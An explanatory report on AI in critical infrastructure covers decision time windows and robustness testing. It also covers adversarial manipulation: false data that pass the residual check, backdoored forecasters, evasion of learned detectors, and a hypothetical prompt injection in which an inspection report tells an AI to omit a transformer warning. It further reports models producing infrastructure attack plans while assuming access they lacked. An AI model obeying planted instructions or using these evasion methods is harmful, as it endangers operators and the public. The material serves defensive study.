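# Adversarial manipulation and human control of AI in critical infrastructure when decisions must be fast

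## Where AI is used in critical infrastructure and how long decisions can wait

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and payments. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. In a waterworks, OT includes the controller that opens a valve and the screen on which an operator watches the valve, while the billing system is ordinary information technology. Payment networks differ from the other examples because they mostly move records.

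Engineers automated critical infrastructure long before they used machine learning, largely with fixed rules that they wrote and tested themselves. Machine learning software derives its behaviour from data, so an attacker who alters the data can alter the output. The person responsible for catching bad output may have very little time to do it. That time depends on where the AI is used, what its owners allow it to do, and how quickly the equipment around it can be damaged.

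### From the sensor to the office

The Purdue Model is a common way to sort the computers of an industrial site into levels, from the machinery up to the business. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology (OT), which gives examples of AI use at each level. Some of the examples are established and others only potential, so the list can't be read as a record of where AI is already in use.

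A water-pumping station makes the levels easier to picture.

- Level 0 holds the field devices, here a pressure sensor and the motor on a valve. Their readings supply the data for training predictive models and for spotting significant deviations.
- Level 1 holds the local controllers, small rugged computers that read the sensor and start or stop the pump. Some modern ones run a lightweight, pre-trained model that detects anomalies on the spot or helps to keep the equipment in a known safe state.
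- Level 2 is local supervision: the control software and screens for one process. A model at this level can pick up early signs of a failing pump and alert the operator.
- Level 3 covers the whole site, including the "historian", a database of past readings. Models use that history to predict which equipment will need maintenance, and they can also give operators recommendations.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Language models and AI agents can improve office workflows here, and other AI tools can search plant and office data together for signs of an intruder.

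According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. One practical reason to keep slow or unpredictable software at the higher levels is that OT often has strict timing requirements, which an AI system may fail to meet. The agencies note that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

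### What the AI does, and what kind of system it is

The level does not settle how much authority the AI has. Three roles are worth keeping apart.

In a detecting role, the AI flags an abnormal condition or forecasts a quantity such as tomorrow's demand, and people or other software decide how to respond.

In a recommending role, the AI proposes one or more actions. A person chooses among them or rejects them all, and the equipment does not move until the person has decided.

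In an acting role, the AI sends the command itself. People have configured it and may be watching, but nobody approves each command.

The technology used for the role also varies. A trained predictor learns from past examples how inputs relate to a result, then estimates the result for new inputs. For instance, a predictor trained on several years of temperatures and electricity demand can estimate demand on a day forecast to reach 34 degrees.

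A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, which action to take in each situation. Its designers give it a numerical reward after each step, and training pushes it towards the actions that bring the most reward over time.

A language-model agent is a program that uses the output of a large language model to trigger actions, such as searching a database, running a simulation or sending a command. A large language model is software trained on vast amounts of text to answer written prompts.

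Designers specify what they want from a reinforcement learning controller through its reward. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) defines the quantity to maximise as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward penalises overloaded lines but ignores wear on the switches, training will produce a controller that spares the lines and wears out the switches. The controller follows a learned rule that scored well in training and gives the operator no stated reason for its actions.

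Language-model agents can give reasons in fluent prose, but they can also fabricate plausible falsehoods. Engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same question can get different answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also lists limited training data from the power industry and a lack of adaptation to physical principles as weaknesses. CISA and its partners conclude that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

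### What is running and what is still on trial

Nobody outside the companies that run critical infrastructure has a full list of where they use AI. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, which officials called one of the first efforts of its kind in the United States, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a similar review the next month. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reported that his office knew the state's utilities used AI, but the extent was not public. This section therefore relies on operators and vendors that chose to publish, most of them in electricity.

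Detection and forecasting are the easiest uses to find. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, listed two machine-learning tools in current use in August 2025. One forecasts the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other looks for anomalies in market prices. ERCOT listed all the other uses it discussed for its own operations as potential. In New York, the named uses are facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities have adopted AI for demand forecasting and setting maintenance priorities, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back other applications. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

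Tools that recommend actions to operators have reached a few control rooms. The best documented is GridOptions at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, which suggests ways to relieve congested lines by rearranging the network's connections. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It presents evidence for and against several options, whereas a simpler tool would offer one proposal to accept or reject. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool showed that even simple rearrangements could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%, and it screens the options with fast load-flow calculations, which are conventional physics. A control-room tool described as AI can therefore use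 less machine learning than the label suggests. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* says that tools of this type remain in "assistance mode".

Railways have comparable software. The Swiss Federal Railways' control system monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options, though Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that traditional railway systems rely heavily on operations research (mathematical optimisation without learning). They describe air traffic management as human-centred, with people ultimately responsible for safety.

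Cases of AI acting by itself are rarer, and the clearest comes from Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid. Supply and demand on a grid must balance at every moment, and when they differ, Swissgrid buys "control energy" to restore the balance. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a February 2026 company post, Steiner reports that Swissgrid's Optimizer now works out which control energy the grid needs and activates it fully automatically, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Swissgrid brought the Optimizer into live operation between January and May 2025.

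At first the Optimizer only made recommendations, and the control room hardly used it, partly because using it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, and later let the software carry out its recommendations without asking the operators. That may well have been sensible for routine purchases of balancing energy. But Steiner, a communication manager at the company, gives no figures for errors or savings and calls the system a "pilot application", so there is little evidence of how well it works.

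The other case in which AI acts directly is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several reinforcement-learning agents from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, "directly and autonomously control" acid gas removal there, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. This is the vendor's account, and the same announcement described the installation as still under detailed evaluation.

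Much of the rest is still being tested or planned. Great Britain's system operator, NESO, wants AI to help instruct power stations and batteries, but the deliverables in *The Volta programme* are designs, an architecture plan, a roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. In a benchmarking report on software for rearranging networks, NESO found that only a handful of transmission operators were in the early stages of implementing machine learning.

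Language models for the control room are at a similar stage. A US national laboratory has developed eGridGPT, an assistant that combines a language model with grid simulations. According to NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), the project aims to find out whether a chatbot could become trustworthy enough to help operators.

Reinforcement learning for transmission grids has mostly been tested in competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019, using simulated networks that advance in five-minute steps. The results give reason for modest expectations. According to Van der Sar and colleagues, the second-placed team in 2022 used brute-force search after failing to do better with reinforcement learning, and the third-placed entry used no learning.

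The industry has no settled test yet for when such a tool is ready for use outside the simulator. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that EPRI, the US electric power research institute, has started to write one with more than 25 founding members, including the grid operators PJM and MISO.

### Decision windows and time pressure

The decision window is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. Time pressure exists when a sound decision would take at least most of that window.

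Time pressure therefore depends on how much time is needed to decide and act relative to how much is available. Thirty seconds is enough for a decision that takes two seconds, but thirty days is too short to replace a failing transformer if the new one takes forty days to arrive.

The start of the window can also move, because the window opens when a person or system detects a usable sign of a problem. A good forecast therefore makes it longer. Air traffic planners balance flights against controllers' workload up to seven days ahead, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues say leaves people ample time to review automated recommendations. The first version of TenneT's tool dealt with congestion a day ahead, according to *GridOptions tool*. A sensor that reports a fault late, whether by accident or because an attacker has tampered with it, leaves people less time to decide.

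Official documents specify response times for some power grid and aviation equipment. Great Britain's Grid Code calls for protection equipment at the 400-kilovolt level to clear a fault within 80 milliseconds. The European Union's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation gives the first reserves against a frequency deviation 30 seconds to reach full output in continental Europe. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, issues an instruction to climb or descend roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should begin to respond within five seconds, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2011 introduction to the system.

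Time limits vary more in the slower cases. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) allows at most 30 minutes to bring a grid back within limits that, if exceeded, could cause cascading outages. For plant alarms, the industry standard ISA-18.2 sets no universal time limit, because the time available depends on the process. It treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable load for one operator.

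| Situation | Time available | Source of the figure | What a person can do within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on a 400-kilovolt line | 80 milliseconds | Grid Code, Great Britain | Nothing; people choose the settings beforehand |
| Sudden loss of a power station | 30 seconds to full reserve output | EU transmission guideline | Watch, and prepare the next step |
| Two aircraft on a collision course | About 15 to 35 seconds | Federal Aviation Administration | Follow the instruction |
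| Alarm in a process plant | Usually minutes, specific to each alarm | ISA-18.2, which sets no fixed figure | Diagnose and correct, if few alarms arrive together |
| Grid outside its secure limits | At most 30 minutes | NERC | Compare a few remedies and order one |
| Generator likely to fail | 30 days | Fictional example by CISA and ASD's ACSC | Inspect the machine, seek a second opinion, schedule the repair |

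The rows measure somewhat different things. The first two are deadlines for equipment, the aircraft row is a warning time, and NERC's half hour is a maximum, though a particular emergency may require faster action. The maintenance figure is a target that a fictional company sets for its AI in the agencies' example assessment.

Still, the longest time, 30 days, is about 32 million times the shortest, 80 milliseconds, so "a human in the loop" cannot mean the same thing at both ends. In the fastest rows, the established equipment follows fixed logic that engineers can test in advance. The published uses of machine learning are mostly in the slow rows, where a person could in principle check everything. The difficult cases are in between, at minutes to tens of minutes, where a person has time to take part but often not enough time to do it well.

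### Fifteen minutes on an overloaded line

A transmission line overheats if it carries too much power. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that the hot line then sags dangerously close to the ground or equipment is damaged, so disconnecting the line, automatically or manually, is often less harmful. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them too. Heating takes time, so the operator has a window in which to act.

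In this example, which uses invented numbers, a power line has a continuous limit of 1,000 megawatts. A neighbouring line trips, and the flow jumps to 1,150 megawatts, which the operator's rules allow for 15 minutes. The operator can reduce the flow by lowering one power station's output and raising another's, which shifts 30 megawatts a minute. For simplicity, the example assumes that each megawatt shifted takes a full megawatt off the line. On a real network it would take off only a fraction of a megawatt, so the shift would have to be larger.

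| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | New measurements arrive, the alarm appears, the operator reads it | 2 |
| Diagnosis | The operator confirms the reading, finds the tripped line and runs a load-flow study | 4 |
| Decision | The operator weighs the remedies and picks one | 2 |
| Execution | The control room instructs both stations, and they confirm | 2 |
| Physical response | The stations shift 150 megawatts at 30 a minute | 5 |

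Detection, execution and physical response take nine of the fifteen minutes, and nothing done in the control room can shorten the physical response. Diagnosis takes four of the remaining six minutes, which leaves two to choose what to do.

Small changes can take away most of the time for diagnosis and decision. If the stations can shift only 15 megawatts a minute, the physical response takes ten minutes, which leaves one minute to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. If the alarm instead arrives four minutes late, that time falls from six minutes to two.

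Rearranging the network can leave more time to decide, because the flows change almost as soon as the switches operate. With the same two minutes each for detection and execution, the operator would have about eleven minutes to think. That is too short to check every option. One competition network with 36 substations offered roughly 65,000 possible actions, and at one second per simulation a full search would take 18 hours. Software that narrows those options to three does something no operator could do in the time available. If each of the three takes a minute and a half to study, the checks and the four minutes of diagnosis take eight and a half minutes in total, which fits within the eleven.

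The steps fit in the available time only if the operator begins promptly and nothing else goes wrong. On a busy day, the obvious step to skip is the four-minute diagnosis, since the software has already supplied an account of what happened. But skipping it would also skip the check on whether the line was overloaded at all.

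## How AI inputs, training data and instructions can be manipulated

The alarm in that example could have been false. The line might have been carrying a harmless 900 megawatts while the screen showed 1,150, because a meter had failed or because someone had altered the reading to make the operator shift generation unnecessarily. Adversarial manipulation is the deliberate alteration of an AI system's inputs, training data or instructions so that it gives an output the attacker wants. Several other problems, such as a failed meter, look much the same to operators in the control room.

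### What counts as manipulating an AI

Suppose software at a pumping station reads the pressure in a water main and decides when to run the pump. One night the pump stays off and a district loses water.

The pressure gauge may have jammed at a high value. This is an unintentional sensor fault, and a jammed gauge will usually disagree with others nearby. Or the town may have grown since engineers trained the software, so that a pressure that used to be enough for the night no longer is. Engineers call this model drift, and it can also happen without tampering.

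An attacker could also have logged in to the pump's controller and switched the pump off. This ordinary intrusion would have worked just as well at a station with no AI. A language model might have helped the attacker find the login page, but AI would then be the attacker's tool rather than the target.

Tests of whether AI can help plan attacks on infrastructure do not measure whether an attacker can fool a utility's own AI. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes one such test. The security company Frenos tested ten AI models, and the three best commercial ones produced workable plans for attacking industrial systems in 89.5 to 92.9% of attempts. Frenos supplied the models with information and used simulated environments, and the models sometimes assumed access they did not have.

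The dry district counts as adversarial manipulation only if the attacker either fed the software a false pressure reading or tampered with its training data, and the software then kept the pump off by itself.

An intrusion can be the first step of a manipulation, because an attacker often has to break in before altering anything. Power engineers use "false data injection" for altered measurements in a monitoring system, whether or not machine learning is involved. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks on machine learning in power grids in *Data Poisoning* and noted that this term partly overlaps with "data poisoning", which seemed to them more specific to machine learning.

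### Inputs, training data and instructions

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can change. Without one, the claim that someone can fool an AI means little, because an attacker who controls every input can make almost any software give wrong answers. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has inside knowledge of the model or its data, and "black-box" if the attacker has to estimate them from outside.

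Most of the research on power grids concerns inputs that the attacker alters while the AI is running. Agah and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where x is the true input, y the correct answer, θ the set of numbers that training has fixed inside the model, and L a measure of how wrong the output is. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes L as large as possible while staying small enough to avoid the checks for bad data. The model itself stays intact, and its output recovers as soon as the inputs are clean again.

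An attacker may need to change very little to disrupt load forecasting. The forecasting software fetches temperatures from an outside weather service, and an error of even one degree can cause a large over- or underestimate of demand. Operators may then start generators that nobody needs or, if the forecast is too low, have to cut customers off.

An attacker can also act much earlier, by altering the data the model learns from. The fault is then in the model's parameters, θ, and remains even when the inputs are clean. With a backdoor, the fault affects the output only when the inputs contain a hidden trigger. For example, a demand forecaster might be trained on thousands of ordinary days plus some doctored ones, in which an unusual pattern in the morning readings precedes an invented evening peak. The model learns to predict the peak when it sees the pattern. Its forecasts remain good on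 ordinary days and in the acceptance test, because the test data don't contain the pattern. When the attacker later inserts the pattern into the live readings, the model forecasts a false peak.

Agah and colleagues found far less research on poisoned training data than on altered inputs. They attribute this to an assumption that training is secure. That assumption looks weaker on a grid that changes quickly, because operators have to update their models often. One approach to load forecasting trains a shared model across many participants, who keep their data private and send only model updates to a central server. This reduces the influence of any single contaminated participant but gives an attacker more participants to choose from.

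Attackers can manipulate language-model agents using text alone, without altering numerical data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to how agents handle text. Ordinary programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels, but an agent combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever its tools retrieve from files, databases or websites into one text. Markers separate the parts, but the model processes them as a single sequence, and nothing forces it to treat a sentence from a file only as information. If that sentence is phrased as an instruction, the agent may follow it.

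Suppose an operator asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's inspection reports, and a contractor's report contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to leave out the warning about transformer 3. The operator gets a fluent summary with the warning missing. The attacker needed only the ability to submit a report, not access to the control room.

In indirect prompt injection, the malicious instruction arrives in material the agent reads, not from the person using it. An attacker can also type instructions directly into the agent, or plant them in its training data or the reference documents it searches. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 20 used the indirect route, and 28 assumed the attacker had no inside access to the model. The targets were tools such as coding assistants, browsers and paper-reviewing tools, so the evidence applies to infrastructure only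 by analogy.

Making an agent ignore every instruction it finds in a document would prevent it from doing many useful tasks, such as following a maintenance manual or acting on a configuration file. In these tasks, the agent has to let the text determine what it does next. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing tests because they suppress this kind of text, and that none of the eight they tested combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

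### Why consistent false data pass the standard check

Grid operators use software that combines many meter readings into one estimate of the state of the grid, then tests whether the readings fit that estimate. Any AI tool that works from the estimate inherits its errors, including those caused by bad readings the test misses.

In simplified form, the readings follow

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, and x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid. H is a table of numbers, determined by the network's layout and electrical properties, that converts a state into the expected readings. The term e is ordinary meter error.

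There are more meters than unknowns, so in general no x fits all the readings exactly. The software picks the one that makes the sum of the squared mismatches smallest, the "least-squares" fit. If all meters are equally accurate, the estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The remaining mismatches are the residual, r = z − Hx̂. If the residual exceeds a set threshold, the software flags bad data.

Now let an attacker choose any shift c in the state and add Hc to the readings. Because (HᵀH)⁻¹ and HᵀH cancel, the new estimate is

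(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The attacker shifts the estimate by exactly the chosen amount without changing the residual, so tightening the threshold on the residual doesn't help.

For example, two meters might measure the flow on the same line, where the true flow is 100. Because both measure the same flow, H repeats it once for each meter, and the least-squares estimate is the average of the two readings.

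| Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 |
| 120 and 100 | 110 | +10 and −10 |
| 120 and 120 | 120 | 0 and 0 |
| 120, 120 and, on a third meter, 100 | 113.3 | +6.7, +6.7 and −13.3 |

An attacker who changes only one meter leaves residuals of plus and minus 10, which a sensible threshold will catch, but changing both leaves no residuals and makes the estimate wrong by 20.

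The last row adds a meter that the attacker cannot reach. The residuals reappear, so the operator learns that something is wrong. But the untouched meter has the largest residual, so a routine that discards the worst-fitting reading would remove the only correct one.

The test checks whether the readings agree with one another. It protects well against random faults, since broken meters rarely produce errors that match. A deliberate attacker can defeat it, but has to know the relevant part of H and change every meter that Hc affects. The result is exact only for the simplified equations above. Real power flows are not quite linear, so false data built from those equations will generally leave some mismatch.

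### How physical laws restrict the attacker

Early attacks on AI in power systems mostly borrowed their methods from image recognition, where attacks are easier because no physical law constrains how pixels relate to each other. An attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly so that the model assigns a different label, while the picture looks the same to a person.

Physical laws tie the readings on a power grid together. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a junction and leave on two lines carrying 60 and 40. To make the first line read 80, an attacker must also change the inflow reading to 120 or the second line's reading to 20, and either change has to fit the readings beyond the junction.

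*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), by a task force of the engineering society IEEE, compares a standard attack on an image classifier with the same attack on a learned detector of false grid data. The attack computes which small change to each input would most mislead the model. Against the image classifier, stronger changes quickly raised the success rate and barely altered how the picture looked. The success rate against the grid detector stayed low while the residual climbed, and the ordinary check caught the attack before it became effective.

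Researchers have since built attacks that take false data that already pass the residual test and adjust them to evade the learned detector as well. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, adjustments that fool the detector more often generally distort the original false data more, which leaves less of the effect the attacker wanted.

This protection also covers only data constrained by the equations. Flows and voltages have to balance, but no comparable law fixes tomorrow's temperature to within a degree, and none governs the wording of an inspection report. A forecast of solar output at midnight would still look absurd, but a false forecast can fall anywhere within a wide range of plausible values.

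### A backdoored forecast and a misled detector

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, tested how much damage a backdoored forecasting model could do to a local distribution network. Their attacker poisons the training data and later places a trigger in the live inputs. The attacker can observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecasting model and the software that uses its forecasts to plan operations, but does not know the model's design.

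The tests used four standard simulated networks, with 13, 33, 69 and 123 connection points, and three planning tasks. In each run, the model forecast a day of solar and other local resources in 15-minute steps, the planning software made a schedule from the forecast, and the simulation applied that schedule to the actual conditions. The table gives averages over the four networks. The "gap" is how much worse the schedule scored than the best possible one, so 0.11 means 11% worse. A violation is a voltage more than 5% from its nominal value.

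| Task | Gap, clean model | Gap, backdoor active | Violations, clean model | Violations, backdoor active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Cheapest dispatch | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric-car charging | 0.031 | 0.278 | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In one run on the 33-point network, the triggered forecast overstated upcoming solar power. The batteries did not charge enough in advance, the network had to buy electricity at peak prices, and the schedule reduced or interrupted a lot of evening car charging. The voltage equipment kept the same settings. When Chen and colleagues removed the option of limiting car charging, the planning software could not find a workable schedule.

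The backdoor was hard to notice. On clean inputs, the backdoored model forecast nearly as well as a model without the backdoor, with an average squared error of 0.050 against 0.046 on the 33-point network. Two anomaly detectors performed barely better than chance on the poisoned data.

The attack mostly makes operation expensive and sloppy rather than causing a blackout, since more than 99% of voltages stayed within limits on average even with the backdoor active. The attacker also needs access to the training data and, later, to the live inputs. The published procedure alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the forecasting model, so the results seem to fit a dishonest supplier of finished models better than an outsider who slips a few records into an archive.

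AI that looks for attacks can become the target. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a control centre that combines three learned models to identify which transmission lines someone has cut or damaged. The attacker can disconnect lines, block the measurements from the affected area and falsify some readings around its edge. The attacker knows only the local part of the network and has intercepted some of the detector's past outputs. The attacker uses these to build an imitation of the detector and practises on it without querying the real one.

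In the main test, the attacker could change at most nine readings, each by no more than 25%. On a simulated 30-point network, the detector then missed at least one damaged line in 74.0% of the cases where it had previously found them all. On a 118-point network, the figure was 46.3%. Random changes under the same limits caused such misses in about 25% of cases on both networks, so a large part of the effect came from choosing the changes well. Computing the attacker's changes took a little over a second per case.

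These percentages should be interpreted carefully because the detector was not very good even without an attack. With no falsified readings, it found every damaged line in only 258 of 1,000 cases on the smaller network and 408 of 1,000 on the larger. The attack therefore spoiled a complete detection in about 190 of the 1,000 cases on each network. On the smaller network, it also raised false alarms from about 5% to 50% of the undamaged lines in the area, which could send repair crews to the wrong place.

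Ren and colleagues limit how many readings change and by how much, but their stated constraints do not require the false readings to fit the power-flow equations. They suggest that checking the readings against those equations could expose the attack. It is still unclear how often the same false data would get past an ordinary residual test run alongside the detector.

### Does AI add to the risk?

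AI makes infrastructure easier to attack only if four things are true. Outsiders must be able to reach some of what the AI reads or learns from. They must be able to use that access to steer its output. The output must lead to action before anyone corrects it. And the outsiders must gain something they could not have gained with the same effort without the AI.

The claim about access has decent support, at least for forecasting. Zografopoulos and colleagues list market data, weather feeds, cloud services and readings from small local generators and batteries among the inputs that price forecasts may use, and a grid operator controls few of these from end to end. Measurements inside a transmission control centre are much harder to reach.

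Simulations leave little doubt that attackers can steer a model's output. Chen et al. and Ren et al. both did this without knowing the model's design, though both gave the attacker other substantial powers.

The experiments are least informative about whether a wrong output would be acted on. Chen and colleagues executed every schedule without human review, which is closer to Swissgrid's automatic purchases of balancing energy than to the Dutch tool that proposes remedies to an operator. Requiring an operator to approve each action gives some protection, but less if the operator's screen uses the same false data.

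The benefit to the attacker is more disputed. One objection is that someone who can alter a control centre's measurements is already deep inside its systems and could do harm directly. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the attacker is already cutting transmission lines. The false-data derivation works against conventional software that contains no AI. Large-scale harm also doesn't require the victim to use AI. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe attacks in which someone takes over many internet-connected car chargers or heat pumps and disturbs the grid by switching them on or off at the same time.

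The objection holds for attackers who already control the measurements. It is weaker when an AI tool gives people influence they would otherwise lack. For example, a contractor who can submit a report or someone who tampers with a weather service cannot open a circuit breaker themselves.

It is fair to compare the AI with whatever it replaces, and a simple formula for demand would also react to a false temperature. Chen and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on plain linear regression, a statistical method far older than today's AI, and it left a gap of 0.335 in voltage control. Their own backdoor, in a modern forecasting model, left a gap of 0.873. The attacks differed as well as the models, so the newer model accounts for only part of the difference. Planted instructions are more clearly a new problem, because a conventional program that files an inspection report does not carry out instructions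 written in it.

Concealment is the best-supported benefit to attackers. The backdoored forecaster did well on clean data, and the false readings in the other experiment hid damage that the detector would have found. If an operator has fifteen minutes to relieve an overloaded line, an attacker who hides the cause for ten of them does a lot of harm without touching any more equipment.

An attack that affects many operators at once is plausible but largely untested. If one supplier sells the same poisoned model to many operators, the same trigger could make it fail in many places. Chen and colleagues showed that their method works on several types of forecasting model, but this does not show that it would work at several utilities.

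How much AI adds to the risk of attack therefore depends on how it is used. A forecast that relies on outside data feeds, or an agent that reads other people's documents, may well give weak attackers a way in that they did not have before. A tool that reads only well-protected measurements adds less risk, mainly the chance that attackers could use it to hide an attack that was already possible.

### What the incident record shows

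The best-known attacks on infrastructure were ordinary intrusions. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite the coordinated attacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and later ransomware and intrusion campaigns against utilities. In *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) add Stuxnet, a worm that manipulated the controllers of uranium centrifuges and caused physical destruction; Triton, malware aimed at industrial safety systems; and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies across the US East Coast. None of these attacks, as described, caused harm through the output of an AI system.

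Yeni Şafak reports that in a more recent attack, on a Mexican water utility in January, the attackers used Anthropic's AI model Claude to identify monitoring interfaces, then failed to breach the operational controls.

The incidents that Zografopoulos and colleagues list include no confirmed manipulation of AI in working infrastructure. They introduce the list with the remark that "the threat model is not hypothetical", which is true of intrusions, but their evidence for the manipulation of AI comes from research. The list covers only a few famous cases, so a confirmed case may exist elsewhere.

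Attackers have had few targets so far because few control rooms have given AI much authority. But a successful manipulation might also go unrecognised. False data of the form Hc do not change the residual, and investigators would need a record of the data the model had processed to trace a bad forecast to a planted trigger. The expert whom Wilden interviewed said most utilities could not reconstruct that record.

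## What robustness means and how far it can be shown

Investigators may fail to recognise a manipulation even after it has done harm, so operators need to know beforehand how much manipulation an AI tool can withstand. Accuracy scores are a poor guide to this. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* that researchers almost always evaluate attack detectors for power grids on clean data, so the scores measure only how well a detector works when nobody is trying to fool it.

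### Acceptable outputs for every input in a set

Robustness is the ability to keep outputs acceptable under every disturbance in a stated set, including the worst one. An AI system f is robust in a situation x if

f(x′) ∈ A(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the list of true readings, x′ is the list that reaches the AI, and ε is the largest distance allowed between them. A(x) is the set of outputs acceptable in the true situation. Researchers often measure this distance as the largest change in any single reading, so if ε is 10%, an attacker can change every reading at once by up to 10%.

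Suppose a tool advises shifting generation whenever a line's reading is above 1,000 megawatts. The true flow is 950, so the only acceptable advice is not to shift. With errors of up to 3%, the reading stays below 979 and the tool is robust. With errors of up to 10%, the reading can reach 1,045 and the tool may advise a needless shift. At a true flow of 800, the tool is robust even to 10% errors, because the reading can't exceed 880. A claim of robustness must therefore state both the size of the errors and the range of situations it covers. Any tool with a threshold will fail for some true flow just below it, unless its owner considers a small needless shift acceptable.

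An output can also change a great deal and remain acceptable. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tested attacks on a controller for a building's battery. Attacks designed to cause any change altered about 99% of the controller's actions, but electricity use rose only from 88% to 91–93% of what the building would have used without the controller. An attack designed to cause the worst possible action each time raised it to 327%, but had to distort temperature readings by several degrees, which made the attack obvious.

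A tool can have high average accuracy without being robust. If it fails in 10 of 10,000 situations, it is 99.9% accurate, but an attacker who can steer it into those 10 can still make it fail. The average also depends on how the tool is tested. Hoque and colleagues' detector scored 0.96 out of 1 when they shuffled the data before setting some aside for testing, because shuffling put near-copies of the test data into the training data. When they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data, it averaged 0.88.

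Reliability under random faults concerns errors that nobody chose. Such a fault rarely lands on one of the 10 bad situations, whereas an attacker looks for them. Some tests described as robustness tests involve no false inputs. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) had a simulated opponent disconnect power lines while the controller still received accurate readings, which tests how well the controller copes with a damaged grid.

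Resilience is the ability to recover after performance has fallen. A controller that orders a wrong switch and corrects it an hour later is resilient but not robust.

### A grid controller under three kinds of false input

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured both properties in one trained reinforcement-learning agent, which relieves congestion by rearranging connections on a standard simulated grid with 14 connection points. They averaged the results over 35 runs, each covering up to four weeks in 8,064 five-minute steps. The disturbances altered only the readings that the agent received. In the intended use, a dispatcher can reject the agent's advice, but the simulation carried out every action.

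The first disturbance imitated failing meters and communications. At each step, with a probability between 20% and 100%, one more randomly chosen reading went wrong and stayed wrong for half an hour on average. A fifth of these faults set the reading to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor.

The second came from a gradient-based attacker. At every step, this program nudges each reading slightly up and down, records how the agent's score for its preferred action changes, and then moves all the readings in the direction that lowers that score most. Tjhay and colleagues capped each change at 10% because an earlier study had found that a grid's ordinary data check misses changes of that size.

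The third attacker was itself a reinforcement-learning program, trained to choose when and how to do the most damage. At each step it could wait, push the agent towards a particular action with changes of up to 10%, or replace readings with zero or a very large number, in combinations of up to three.

| Measure | Random faults | Gradient-based attacker | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward and survival time, compared with normal | Above 90%, except at the highest fault rate | Above 90% | Below 30% |
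| Reward per action, compared with normal | Clearly lower | Above 120% | Below 30% |
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6 to 34 | 1.7 | 53 |
| Similarity of the changed action to the original (1 = identical) | About 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.025 |

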